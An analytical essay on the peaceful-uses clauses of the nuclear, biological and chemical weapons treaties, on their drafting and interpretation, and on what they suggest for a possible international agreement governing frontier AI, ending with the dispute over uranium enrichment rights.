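# Peaceful-uses clauses as limits on technology control: the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties and a possible AI agreement

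## The treaties, the clauses and the bodies they were meant to limit

A peaceful-uses clause is a treaty provision that protects or promotes civilian use of a technology the treaty also controls. Three arms control treaties contain one: the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in Article IV, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in Article X, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in Article XI. Each treaty deals with a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and weapons uses. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and vaccine makers grow some of the microbes that a weapons programme would want.

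The clauses respond to a fear that any such treaty raises. A body that has to stop a catastrophe needs power over materials, facilities and knowledge, but most people who handle these do so for ordinary reasons, and they fear that the power will be used for other purposes. An inspector looking for weapons may leave with trade secrets, or an exporting government may refuse a sale to protect its own industry while citing security.

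Governments now face the same difficulty with AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. The leaders added that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said there that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on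 its own terms.

None of this is a negotiation yet. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres was asking states to begin discussions. Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, noted both points in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, where it introduced a statement by its president, Aguirre (2026). If talks start, negotiators will have to draft an article that protects ordinary use, and the three older treaties are the obvious place to look for wording.

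### What each treaty bans, and who checks

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. Five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agree not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them. All other parties agree not to make or acquire them. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The non-nuclear-weapon states must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, so inspectors normally work in civilian plants.

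Article IV is the counterpart to those duties. It preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the weapons ban, and requires all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reads the treaty as recognising a right that every sovereign state already had, without granting or enlarging it. On this reading, the treaty does not protect a programme that a state runs in secret. Goodman spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, and supplier governments prefer this reading, but it fits the text well.

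The BWC was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties. No party may develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in amounts that have no protective or other peaceful justification, nor any equipment for delivering them as weapons. The treaty has no formal verification system and no implementing agency, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group in Washington. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts to the region, and neither reached a conclusion. States have never agreed on a system of checks, partly because any country with a developed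 pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons, so a serious inspectorate would have to examine a very large part of ordinary biology.

The first paragraph of Article X of the BWC, as printed by the National Academies Press, repeats the nuclear treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange", this time for the peaceful use of biological agents. It also obliges parties that are able to do so to help others apply biology against disease. The second paragraph, quoted in UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance*, requires parties to carry out the convention in a way that will "avoid hampering" economic or technological development.

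Under the CWC, parties undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, according to extracts in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. On paper, this treaty has the strongest inspection powers of the three. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections, and any party may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, according to *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The civilian chemical industry can operate under the treaty because it lists purposes that it does not prohibit. The OPCW gives these as industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on a chemical's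 toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The agency calls the combination of ban and trade "a very delicate balancing-act".

Article XI of the CWC is the longest of the clauses. As reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*, it contains the familiar duty not to hamper development and provision for exchanging materials and knowledge, and adds rules on trade. Parties may not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. They also may not use the convention as grounds for measures it does not provide for or permit, and they must review their trade rules to bring them into line with the convention.

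### Access and limits

A peaceful-uses clause can promise access to a technology or limit the controls on it. Drafters have usually put both provisions in the same article, often in the same sentence, and much of the later disagreement comes from combining them.

Providing access takes money and an organisation to deliver it, and the nuclear field has both. Goodman reports that the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, an increase about 50 per cent larger than inflation, population growth and a growing membership can explain. The money pays for work such as radiotherapy in poorer countries and the release of sterilised insects to suppress disease. Some donors gave extra for projects in NPT states, as a visible reward for joining the treaty.

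A limit on controls is easy to write into a treaty but hard to enforce, because somebody must have the standing to tell an inspector or a licensing office that it has gone too far. Article III of the NPT contains two such limits, separate from the peaceful-uses clause itself. Safeguards exist "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of the treaty's obligations, and the agency must apply them in a way that complies with Article IV and avoids hampering development.

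A state can have access to technology without a limit on controls, or the reverse. A ministry of health may receive a cancer clinic from the IAEA in the same year that a supplier refuses to sell the country's energy ministry equipment for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium for use in fuel or bombs. A treaty can also tightly restrict inspectors without helping any state build a reactor. Yet states constantly use one to argue for the other. Developing countries have read the "fullest possible exchange", on its face a promise of access, as a limit, arguing that suppliers who must facilitate exchange have no right to restrict exports. Suppliers answer that a duty to facilitate exchange does not oblige anyone to sell. Goodman finds support for the suppliers in the negotiating record, where several countries proposed explicit rights to fuel-cycle technology but failed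 to get them adopted.

The main concern here is limits, because the open question about an AI body is whether anything in its founding treaty could keep it to its task. Access to technology matters mostly as something offered in return for agreement. There is a serious case that writing peaceful-uses clauses is futile. "Expressions of rights have no practical effect," Goodman writes of the nuclear debates, arguing that diplomats at the NPT's periodic reviews would do better to work on practical help. That may well be right about resolutions that merely restate Article IV. Only the record of each clause can show whether it also holds for a rule that requires a named inspectorate to leave a named activity alone.

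### The layers of control

Users of a dangerous technology usually deal with an inspector or a customs form rather than the treaty itself. The control regime, meaning all the rules and bodies that restrict the technology, has four layers, and a clause that binds one layer may not bind the others.

The treaties set out bans and the obligations that go with them. Inspectors check compliance where a treaty provides for inspections. Supplier groups are informal groups of exporting states that agree on what to license or refuse. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which its members set up in 1974 after India's nuclear test. Its guidelines now cover dual-use equipment and put stricter conditions on enrichment technology than the NPT requires. The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological exports. National export controls are the laws under which a government grants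 or refuses a company a licence for a particular shipment.

| Layer | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty duties | Article IV preserves the right to peaceful use | Article X requires parties to avoid hampering development | Article XI requires the same |
| Inspectors | Article III confines them to verification and forbids hampering | None exist | The no-hampering duty covers inspections along with everything else in the convention |
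| Supplier groups | No mention | No mention | Article XI reaches restrictions in other international agreements, if incompatible with the convention |
| National export controls | A minimum (safeguards on exported nuclear goods), with no express maximum | No express maximum | Parties must review their chemical trade rules |

The limits set by the NPT and the BWC get weaker further down the table. Both treaties have provisions that a state can cite directly when it objects to how other parties carry out the treaty, but a state that objects to a refused export licence can cite only the general promise of exchange. The NPT itself requires one export control, which bars parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. Nothing in the treaty prevents suppliers from setting stricter conditions.

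Only the drafters of the CWC tried to include all four layers. But the qualification about compatibility still lets an exporting government argue that its licensing rules serve the convention and therefore comply with it.

Developing countries complain most about export controls. Goodman holds that there is little empirical evidence that these controls infringe anybody's rights, and suppliers argue that controls make trade easier by giving sellers confidence in their customers. Neither argument fully answers the complaint, which is partly about who decides. Security Council sanctions, such as those on Iran, fall outside the four layers because they rest on the UN Charter, not the NPT.

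### A frontier-risk body and its nuclear model

No international agency controls advanced AI. People have proposed a frontier-risk body, an agency with a mandate to prevent catastrophe from the most capable AI systems and, at least in principle, no mandate over the rest. It might set safety standards, check that developers follow them, and apply special rules to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), known as a compute threshold. It would face the dual-use problem from the start, because the chips that train a dangerous model also run translation services and hospital software.

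The IAEA is the usual template for an international AI agency. By mid-2023 both Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an agency modelled on it (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they frequently discuss the IAEA as a model. The model appeals partly because nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for the scale of harm feared from AI, and partly because the IAEA already has working mechanisms that a new agency could adopt. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the agency's verification tools one by one.

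Inspectors might also be able to count chips, as they already count uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so international rules could focus on five to ten companies. The AI supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

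Some proposals for AI governance copy the nuclear regime's political bargain as well as its inspections. The IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology, and Law and Ho ask what AI governance can learn from that double mission. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by Cullen O'Keefe, in which participating states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. This arrangement resembles the NPT's and would probably draw similar complaints. In the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich observes that building the IAEA was never only about managing risk, because those who write the rules for a technology also claim leadership in it. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work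 under an international authority. According to one account in Hatz's review, it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.

Critics of the analogy argue that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that chips give off no detectable radiation, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. They also argue that private companies lead the work and that governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Akash Wasil, writing in Lawfare, adds that the IAEA and the OPCW have had well-documented problems in Iran, Syria and Russia, which any body modeled on them would have to account for. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

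The main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls nuclear-based policy "conceptually flawed" for that reason. For a drafter, this is more a reason to be selective in copying the nuclear precedent than to drop it. The NPT subjects all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's peaceful activities to inspection, and states could accept that because those activities were confined to a fairly small number of sites. The same rule applied to computing would open most of a modern economy to inspection.

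## Choosing the wording: the kinds of clause and what each one binds

The three treaties contain six kinds of provision on peaceful use, which differ in whom they bind and in what a government or an inspector would have to do to breach them. A drafter who copies a whole article from an older treaty copies several kinds at once, and may not notice that the article's most solemn sentence imposes no duty on anyone.

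| Provision | Where | Whom it binds | What would breach it | Main qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | NPT IV.1 | Anyone who interprets the treaty | Reading the treaty itself as a ban on peaceful use | "in conformity with Articles I and II" |
| Right to take part in exchange, duty to facilitate it | NPT IV.2, BWC X.1, CWC XI.2(b) | The parties | Obstructing exchange without a reason the treaty supports | "fullest possible" |
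| Manner-of-implementation clause | NPT III.3, BWC X.2, CWC XI.1 | The parties, and inspectors where they exist | Carrying out the treaty in a way that needlessly hampers development | "designed to" (NPT and BWC only) |
| Ban on incompatible restrictions | CWC XI.2(c) | The parties, in dealings with each other | Keeping a trade restriction that conflicts with the convention | "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" |
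| Ban on using the treaty as a pretext | CWC XI.2(d) | The parties | Citing the convention for a measure outside it | "or permitted" |
| Duty to review trade rules | CWC XI.2(e) | The parties | Never carrying out the review | "object and purpose" |

### Preserving a right

A savings clause protects a right against the treaty that contains it. The best-known example is Article IV.1 of the NPT, under which "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to peaceful nuclear energy (reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010). This clause would defeat a government's argument that the NPT by itself forbids a civilian power station. It has no effect on a refusal to supply technology on other grounds, such as the exporter's own licensing law. The clause is very hard to breach because it requires nobody to do anything.

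Rich countries wanted the sentence as much as poor ones did. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told the Bundestag in April 1967 that his country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on such use (quoted in Shaker 2016). The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by agreeing to the sentence. They put it into the identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967, and its wording did not change after that.

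Two phrases limit the right. Romania thought "without discrimination" too weak and proposed adding "on a basis of equality", but dropped the proposal after Canada's delegate replied that the phrase already meant that. The words "in conformity with Articles I and II" tie the right to the ban on weapons. Brazil tried twice without success to extend the right to nuclear explosives for civil uses, which would have created a loophole in the ban.

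The phrase names only the articles on weapons and omits Article III, on safeguards. Goodman still treats the right as subject to Article III. This omission makes little difference in the NPT, because Article III binds non-nuclear-weapon states anyway. But a drafter who wants the right to depend on accepting inspection should list the inspection article. The sentence also does not define which activities count as peaceful, including whether enrichment does.

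### Promising exchange

Article IV.2 of the NPT gives every party the right to participate in the "fullest possible exchange", which all parties also "undertake to facilitate". Parties "in a position to do so" must also co-operate in contributing to peaceful uses elsewhere. The BWC repeats both sentences with small changes. Article XI of the CWC keeps the right and the duty to facilitate, but not the duty to contribute.

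Almost every word in the nuclear version is there because some government demanded it. The August 1967 draft offered only a right to take part in an exchange of information. Mexico got the words "scientific and technological" added. Nigeria objected that a right to participate means nothing if the states that hold the technology can decline to take part, and asked for a duty to facilitate the exchange.

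Italy wanted equipment and materials in the text. It had little coal or oil, most of its power reactors were American designs that ran on enriched uranium, and it had struggled to get German coal during the war. Its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had gone further by proposing that the nuclear-weapon states transfer fissile material to the others at a reduced price. The negotiators praised this plan but never seriously examined it.

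The United States at first saw no need for Nigeria's words and thought that other parts of the treaty already met Italy's concern. It gave way at the UN General Assembly in May 1968. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that American efforts to prevent Mexican amendments at that stage only partly succeeded. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the "ransom" for other countries' signatures was getting out of control. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, reports the remark in an account that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017) published in translation.

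Mexico had less success with its proposal to give capable parties "the duty to contribute, according to their ability". Canada feared an unrestricted obligation to meet every request, Britain feared that countries would expect to get for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found the wording too sweeping. The final text requires parties only to "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker considers weaker than a plain duty to contribute. Even Mexico's delegate had conceded that the obligation would be "imperfect and general" and that its practical value would depend on the will of the nuclear powers.

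Refusing a single sale probably does not breach the Article IV duty to "facilitate" exchange, because the duty specifies no goods, quantities or prices. A supplier that closed off all nuclear trade with a law-abiding party would find it much harder to claim that it facilitates exchange. The text gives little guidance on cases between these two, and American officials described the duty differently to different audiences. The Atomic Energy Commission assured the US Senate that Article IV would not compel costly new programmes, override American atomic energy law or take away its discretion to decide case by case. At the United Nations, the American delegate presented the final wording as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers". Both statements can be true if the duty concerns a supplier's general conduct rather than any particular deal.

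The exchange paragraph also lacks the phrase about conformity with Articles I and II. Some developing countries later argued that non-proliferation therefore placed no limit on exchange, and suppliers replied that this went against the meaning of the treaty. The suppliers' reading is stronger, since the paragraph covers only exchange "for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy", but repeating the phrase would have prevented the dispute.

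If access to technology is meant to reward countries for joining a treaty, the text has to reserve that access for members. The NPT instead directs contributions "especially" to the territories of non-nuclear-weapon parties, a word Shaker reads as allowing help to countries outside the treaty. US Secretary of State William Rogers told a senator that the treaty drew no distinction between signatories and others. At the 1975 review conference, developing countries asked for preferential treatment for parties and obtained a vague compromise.

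### Regulating how the treaty is carried out

Manner-of-implementation clauses are the most likely to restrain an agency. All three treaties have one, and each uses the passive "shall be implemented" without naming an actor, so the duty falls on whoever does the implementing. That includes the OPCW, which the CWC created. The IAEA is older than the NPT and is not a party to it, so it takes on the duty through the safeguards agreements it signs with individual states.

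The clauses differ in scope and in the standard they set. The NPT's clause covers only safeguards, while those in the BWC and the CWC cover the whole convention. The NPT and the BWC require implementation "in a manner designed to" avoid hampering development, whereas the CWC requires "a manner which avoids hampering" it. Under the older wording, an inspection that accidentally stopped a production line would not be a breach if the agency had designed its procedures sensibly. Under the CWC, compliance depends on the result. The clause cannot rule out all inconvenience, because every inspection takes up a plant's time, so a breach presumably means more interference than verification needs.

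The nuclear clause came out of bargaining over safeguards in the late summer of 1967. US delegates in Geneva told their Soviet counterparts that the Soviet draft was inadequate, partly because it did not clearly state the purpose of safeguards or mention economic and technological development, according to a declassified American history (U.S. Department of State, 2018). On 1 September the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, offered a compromise that did both. It limited safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verification and set out the duty to avoid hampering economic and technological development in almost its final form. The US government saw both changes as Soviet moves towards the interests of US allies in Europe.

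Those allies, and Japan, had nuclear industries for inspectors to visit. According to Timerbaev's account for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland insisted on the clause because they feared industrial espionage and interference with peaceful use. The compromise did not satisfy West Germany. Its ambassador told NATO colleagues on 13 September that the draft was still discriminatory, and objected that it covered facilities as well as nuclear material. The final text restricted safeguards further by requiring them to follow the preamble's principle of tracking the flow of material with instruments "at certain strategic points". Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany were working on ways to simplify inspection along such lines.

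Timerbaev suspected that the commercial complaints were mostly a cover for reluctance to give up nuclear weapons. He may have been right, but he was a Soviet negotiator with little sympathy for West Germany. The wording, which has lasted longer than the dispute, limits the purpose of inspection and indicates a method. Mexico and Nigeria, which had far less to inspect, had concentrated on exchange and got a promise that suppliers could interpret for themselves.

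### The chemical treaty's rules on trade

By the time governments finished the CWC, developing countries had seen how suppliers used that freedom, and a general promise of exchange no longer satisfied them. The main nuclear exporters had worked out their guidelines in secret in the 1970s, and the Non-Aligned summit at Havana in 1979 condemned the exporters' "monopolistic policies". In 1985, while the chemical talks were still going on, exporters set up the Australia Group.

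The chemical industry also made detailed rules more necessary. Zanders and French (1999) point out in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that chemical manufacturing had spread across the world and become important to many developing economies, and that the convention would open parts of it to inspection. They argue that a country with no chemical-armed neighbour gains little security from joining but still pays to implement the treaty, so it needs another reason to join. Several Central African states named Article XI as that reason. The argument draws mainly on which states had joined by May 1998, and it explains why the article mattered better than who wrote each subparagraph. The drafters did make trade one of the treaty's declared aims. The preamble to the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*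 (1992) expressed a desire "to promote free trade in chemicals".

The opening words of Article XI.2, "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", qualify everything in the paragraph. If a trade right conflicts with Article I, which forbids parties to help anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, Article I prevails. The nuclear savings clause is subject to two named articles, but the chemical trade rules are subject to any article an opponent can invoke. The qualifier does not govern Article XI.1, so the duty to avoid hampering is more secure than the more detailed rules in Article XI.2.

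Subparagraph (c) bars restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". A buyer can cite the duty to facilitate exchange as one of those obligations, but a supplier can cite the duty not to assist weapons programmes, and Zanders and French note that Article I does not indicate how parties must fulfil that duty. The test would work much better with a list of permitted restrictions.

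The CWC contains part of such a list. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, according to their importance for weapons and for industry, each with its own transfer rules. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to each other, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and with 30 days' notice to the OPCW. The restrictions on Schedules 2 and 3 fall mainly on countries outside the treaty. Parties had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries three years after the convention entered into force, and may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to them only if the recipient certifies the end use.

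These rules give some substance to subparagraph (d), the clause against pretexts. It forbids parties to use the convention "as grounds for applying any measures" that the convention neither provides for nor permits. Suppose a government stops buying pesticide from another party to rescue a struggling domestic producer, but announces that the convention requires this. The other party has to show that the government relied on the convention and that no provision supports the measure. It does not have to prove the protectionist motive. This is an advantage over a rule against bad faith, because motives are hard to prove.

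The word "permitted" weakens the subparagraph, because international law generally lets states do whatever no rule forbids. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", almost any export control is allowed and the subparagraph adds nothing. If it means that some provision must authorise the measure, a supplier has to find one. The second reading is better because it gives the subparagraph an effect, though suppliers have reason to prefer the first. A drafter could remove the ambiguity by writing "expressly authorised".

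Subparagraph (d) has two other limits. A government that cites only its own law, or gives no reason at all, is not using the convention as grounds. And the duty falls on "the States Parties", so an inspectorate that exceeded its powers would not breach it directly. One could argue that governments that voted for this in the agency's council were themselves misusing the convention, but a drafter whose main worry is the agency should name the agency. The second half of the subparagraph forbids parties to use any other international agreement to pursue an objective inconsistent with the convention.

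The duty to review trade rules, in subparagraph (e), has no deadline and requires no report. A government that reviewed its rules and found them fine would have done most of what the text demands. Because the subparagraph refers to "existing" regulations, it may not cover rules adopted later.

### How an interpreter would read the clauses

Governments argue about what these texts mean using the rules in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That convention does not formally apply to treaties made before it entered into force, but international courts treat the two articles as customary law, which binds states anyway.

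Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to read a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and the other articles, so the missing phrase in the NPT's exchange paragraph matters less than some developing countries hoped. The NPT's Article III makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, so the "fullest possible exchange" cannot mean unconditional exchange. The same method also weakens the position of suppliers who treat the paragraph as if it imposed no obligation, because an interpreter should give "undertake" some effect.

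The parties' later conduct also counts if it shows that they agree on what the words mean. A declaration that a review conference adopts by consensus may qualify. Decades of export licensing do not settle the question when half the membership has objected throughout. The 1975 review conference did not settle it either. It declared that nobody had identified anything in the treaty as affecting the right to peaceful use, but the complaint was about the suppliers' conduct.

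Under Article 32, the negotiating record is secondary. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning, or to find one where the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Goodman relies heavily on the record and goes too far in treating American statements as authoritative. Goodman's reason is that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the talks and wrote the text together, but the Vienna rules give drafters no special authority, and an assurance to the US Senate does not bind a government that never accepted it. The failed amendments are better evidence, since all the negotiators could see what they were rejecting.

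Italy's case shows why it matters where a promise is written. To reassure Italy and others, the General Assembly's resolution commending the NPT included a statement that signatories "will be able to acquire source and special fissionable materials", the raw materials and fuels of nuclear power. The statement creates no duty to supply anybody because it is not in the treaty, though an interpreter may consult it as part of the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty.

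Three other treaties vary the formula:

- The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, has a savings clause in Article 17. It preserves the right to peaceful use "in conformity with this Treaty", and so subjects the right to every article, including those on inspection.
- The 1977 convention on environmental modification, which bans hostile manipulation of the weather and other natural processes, states in Article III that its provisions "shall not hinder" peaceful use. Its exchange clause covers information but not equipment or materials.
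- The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeats the NPT's "inalienable right", but only in its preamble. The words can guide an interpreter there, though no party could breach them.

### A refused reactor vessel

Suppose a drug manufacturer orders a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel, the tank in which a chemical plant combines its ingredients, from a company abroad. Both countries are parties to the CWC, and the OPCW has found nothing wrong in the buyer's country. But the vessel could also be used to make an ingredient for nerve agent, so the exporting government refuses a licence, citing a risk of diversion.

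Article XI lacks a savings clause like the NPT's, but adding one would hardly help the buyer. The buyer's government could insist that the convention does not affect its right to make medicines. The exporter could agree and still refuse the sale, since the buyer would remain free to build a vessel or find another seller.

The exchange clause is more useful to the buyer because it expressly covers equipment. The buyer would argue that blocking an ordinary industrial sale to a party in good standing is the opposite of facilitating exchange. The exporter would reply that it approves most applications and does not owe anyone a particular vessel. The buyer's case would be weak if it rested on one refusal, but fairly strong if the exporter had refused every factory in the country for ten years with no evidence against any of them.

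Under the manner-of-implementation clause, an exporter's obligations depend largely on how it explains refusing a sale. If it says that its licensing law carries out the ban on assisting weapons programmes, it is implementing the convention and has to avoid hampering the buyer's development. It would need to show why the sale carried a risk and why a lesser measure, such as an end-use certificate or a visit to the plant, would not have been enough. If it says that the refusal is purely national policy, the clause does not apply, but the exporter can no longer rely on the ban, which is its best justification.

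Which prohibition the buyer can use depends on the legal basis the exporter cites for its control. If the exporter relies on the convention, subparagraph (d) lets the buyer ask which provision authorises a control on vessels. The schedules cover only chemicals, so the exporter would have to rely on the general wording of Article I. If the exporter relies only on its own law, the buyer can argue under subparagraph (c) that the restriction is incompatible with the duty to facilitate exchange. That argument is reasonable but could fail, because the exporter can answer that a well-founded fear of diversion makes the refusal compatible with the convention, whatever law it cites.

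The duty to review trade rules gives the buyer the least. It concerns regulations on "trade in chemicals", and a vessel is not a chemical. Even if the duty were read to cover vessels, the buyer could ask for a review of the licensing law but could not demand the licence.

The buyer's strongest arguments all depend on knowing why the exporter refused, and none of the six provisions obliges the exporter to give reasons.

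## Defining the protected activity: the dispute over uranium enrichment

The six provisions also leave open which activities count as peaceful, and in the nuclear field governments argue mostly about enrichment. On 5 December 2026 António Guterres told a conference in Doha that the NPT gives countries the right to enrich for civilian purposes up to 3.75 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens and Iran keeps enrichment*. Iran's mission in Vienna replied a day later that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes. It gave the examples of 20 per cent for radioisotopes and higher levels for naval propulsion, as quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026).

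The mission was right that the NPT sets no percentage limit on enrichment. The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty. Guterres was probably thinking of the 2015 deal between Iran and the major powers, which capped Iranian enrichment at 3.67 per cent and set no limit for any other country. The mission's case is much weaker on the separate question of whether submarine fuel is a peaceful purpose.

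### How far reactor fuel is from a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is about 1 per cent heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and the operator draws off the enriched gas from nearer the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. To go from reactor fuel to bomb material, the operator feeds the product through again or reconnects the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages.

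Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. They assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the feed. Making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The table applies the formula to the enrichment levels at issue in the dispute. It assumes that an operator who enriches further from one of these levels recycles the leftover uranium once its uranium-235 concentration has fallen to the natural level.

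| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Other uranium atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90% already done | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | Fuel for some heavy-water reactors | 140 | 0% | 218 |
| 3.67% | Power-reactor fuel; Iran's cap under the 2015 deal | 26 | 73% | 30 |
| 5% | Usual upper end of power-reactor fuel | 19 | 78% | 21 |
| 20% | Research reactors, medical isotopes | 4 | 92% | 4.6 |
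| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 0.7 | 98% | 1.5 |
| 90% | Weapons, some naval reactors | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |

Different assumptions about the waste change the shares by a few percentage points. Most of the work comes early because the plant removes most of the unwanted atoms then. By the time uranium is enriched enough to fuel a power station, the plant has removed about 114 of the 140 other atoms that accompanied each atom of uranium-235.

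The mass of uranium also shrinks quickly as it is enriched. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) cites IAEA estimates from 2025 that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 1.5 kilograms of this material, so the stock would yield a little over 290 kilograms. That would be enough for about ten bombs under the IAEA's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 per bomb.

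A government that wants to prevent bombs therefore has good reason to worry about a plant that has only ever made reactor fuel. Franceschini (2012), in *The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty*, adds that secret enrichment plants give off few physical signs, and that one country's plant may lead its neighbours to build standby enrichment capacity. But anyone who runs power reactors has an ordinary commercial reason to want an enrichment plant, or at least to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

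### Whether the right includes making fuel

Iran claims the widest right. Its working paper for the NPT's review process, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), applies Article IV to every area of peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The paper cites repeated statements by the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, that each country may develop a full national fuel cycle.

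Richer countries have held much the same view. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, complains that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and the United States read the right broadly. He directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which opposes this reading. The center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* concedes that senior officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly accepted that Iran had such a right. The current administration does not accept this claim. At the NPT review conference on 29 April 2026, the American representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary", Energy Central reported.

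Sokolski and Squassoni begin by noting that the treaty never mentions a right to make fuel. Christopher Ford, a former US official, makes a more precise version of the argument on the New Paradigms Forum. He argues that the right covers "research, production and use" of nuclear energy itself, not particular technologies. This reading is grammatically correct, but Article IV alone does not settle whether the right extends to making fuel. A right to produce energy could include making the fuel for it, though a country that can buy fuel does not strictly need to make its own.

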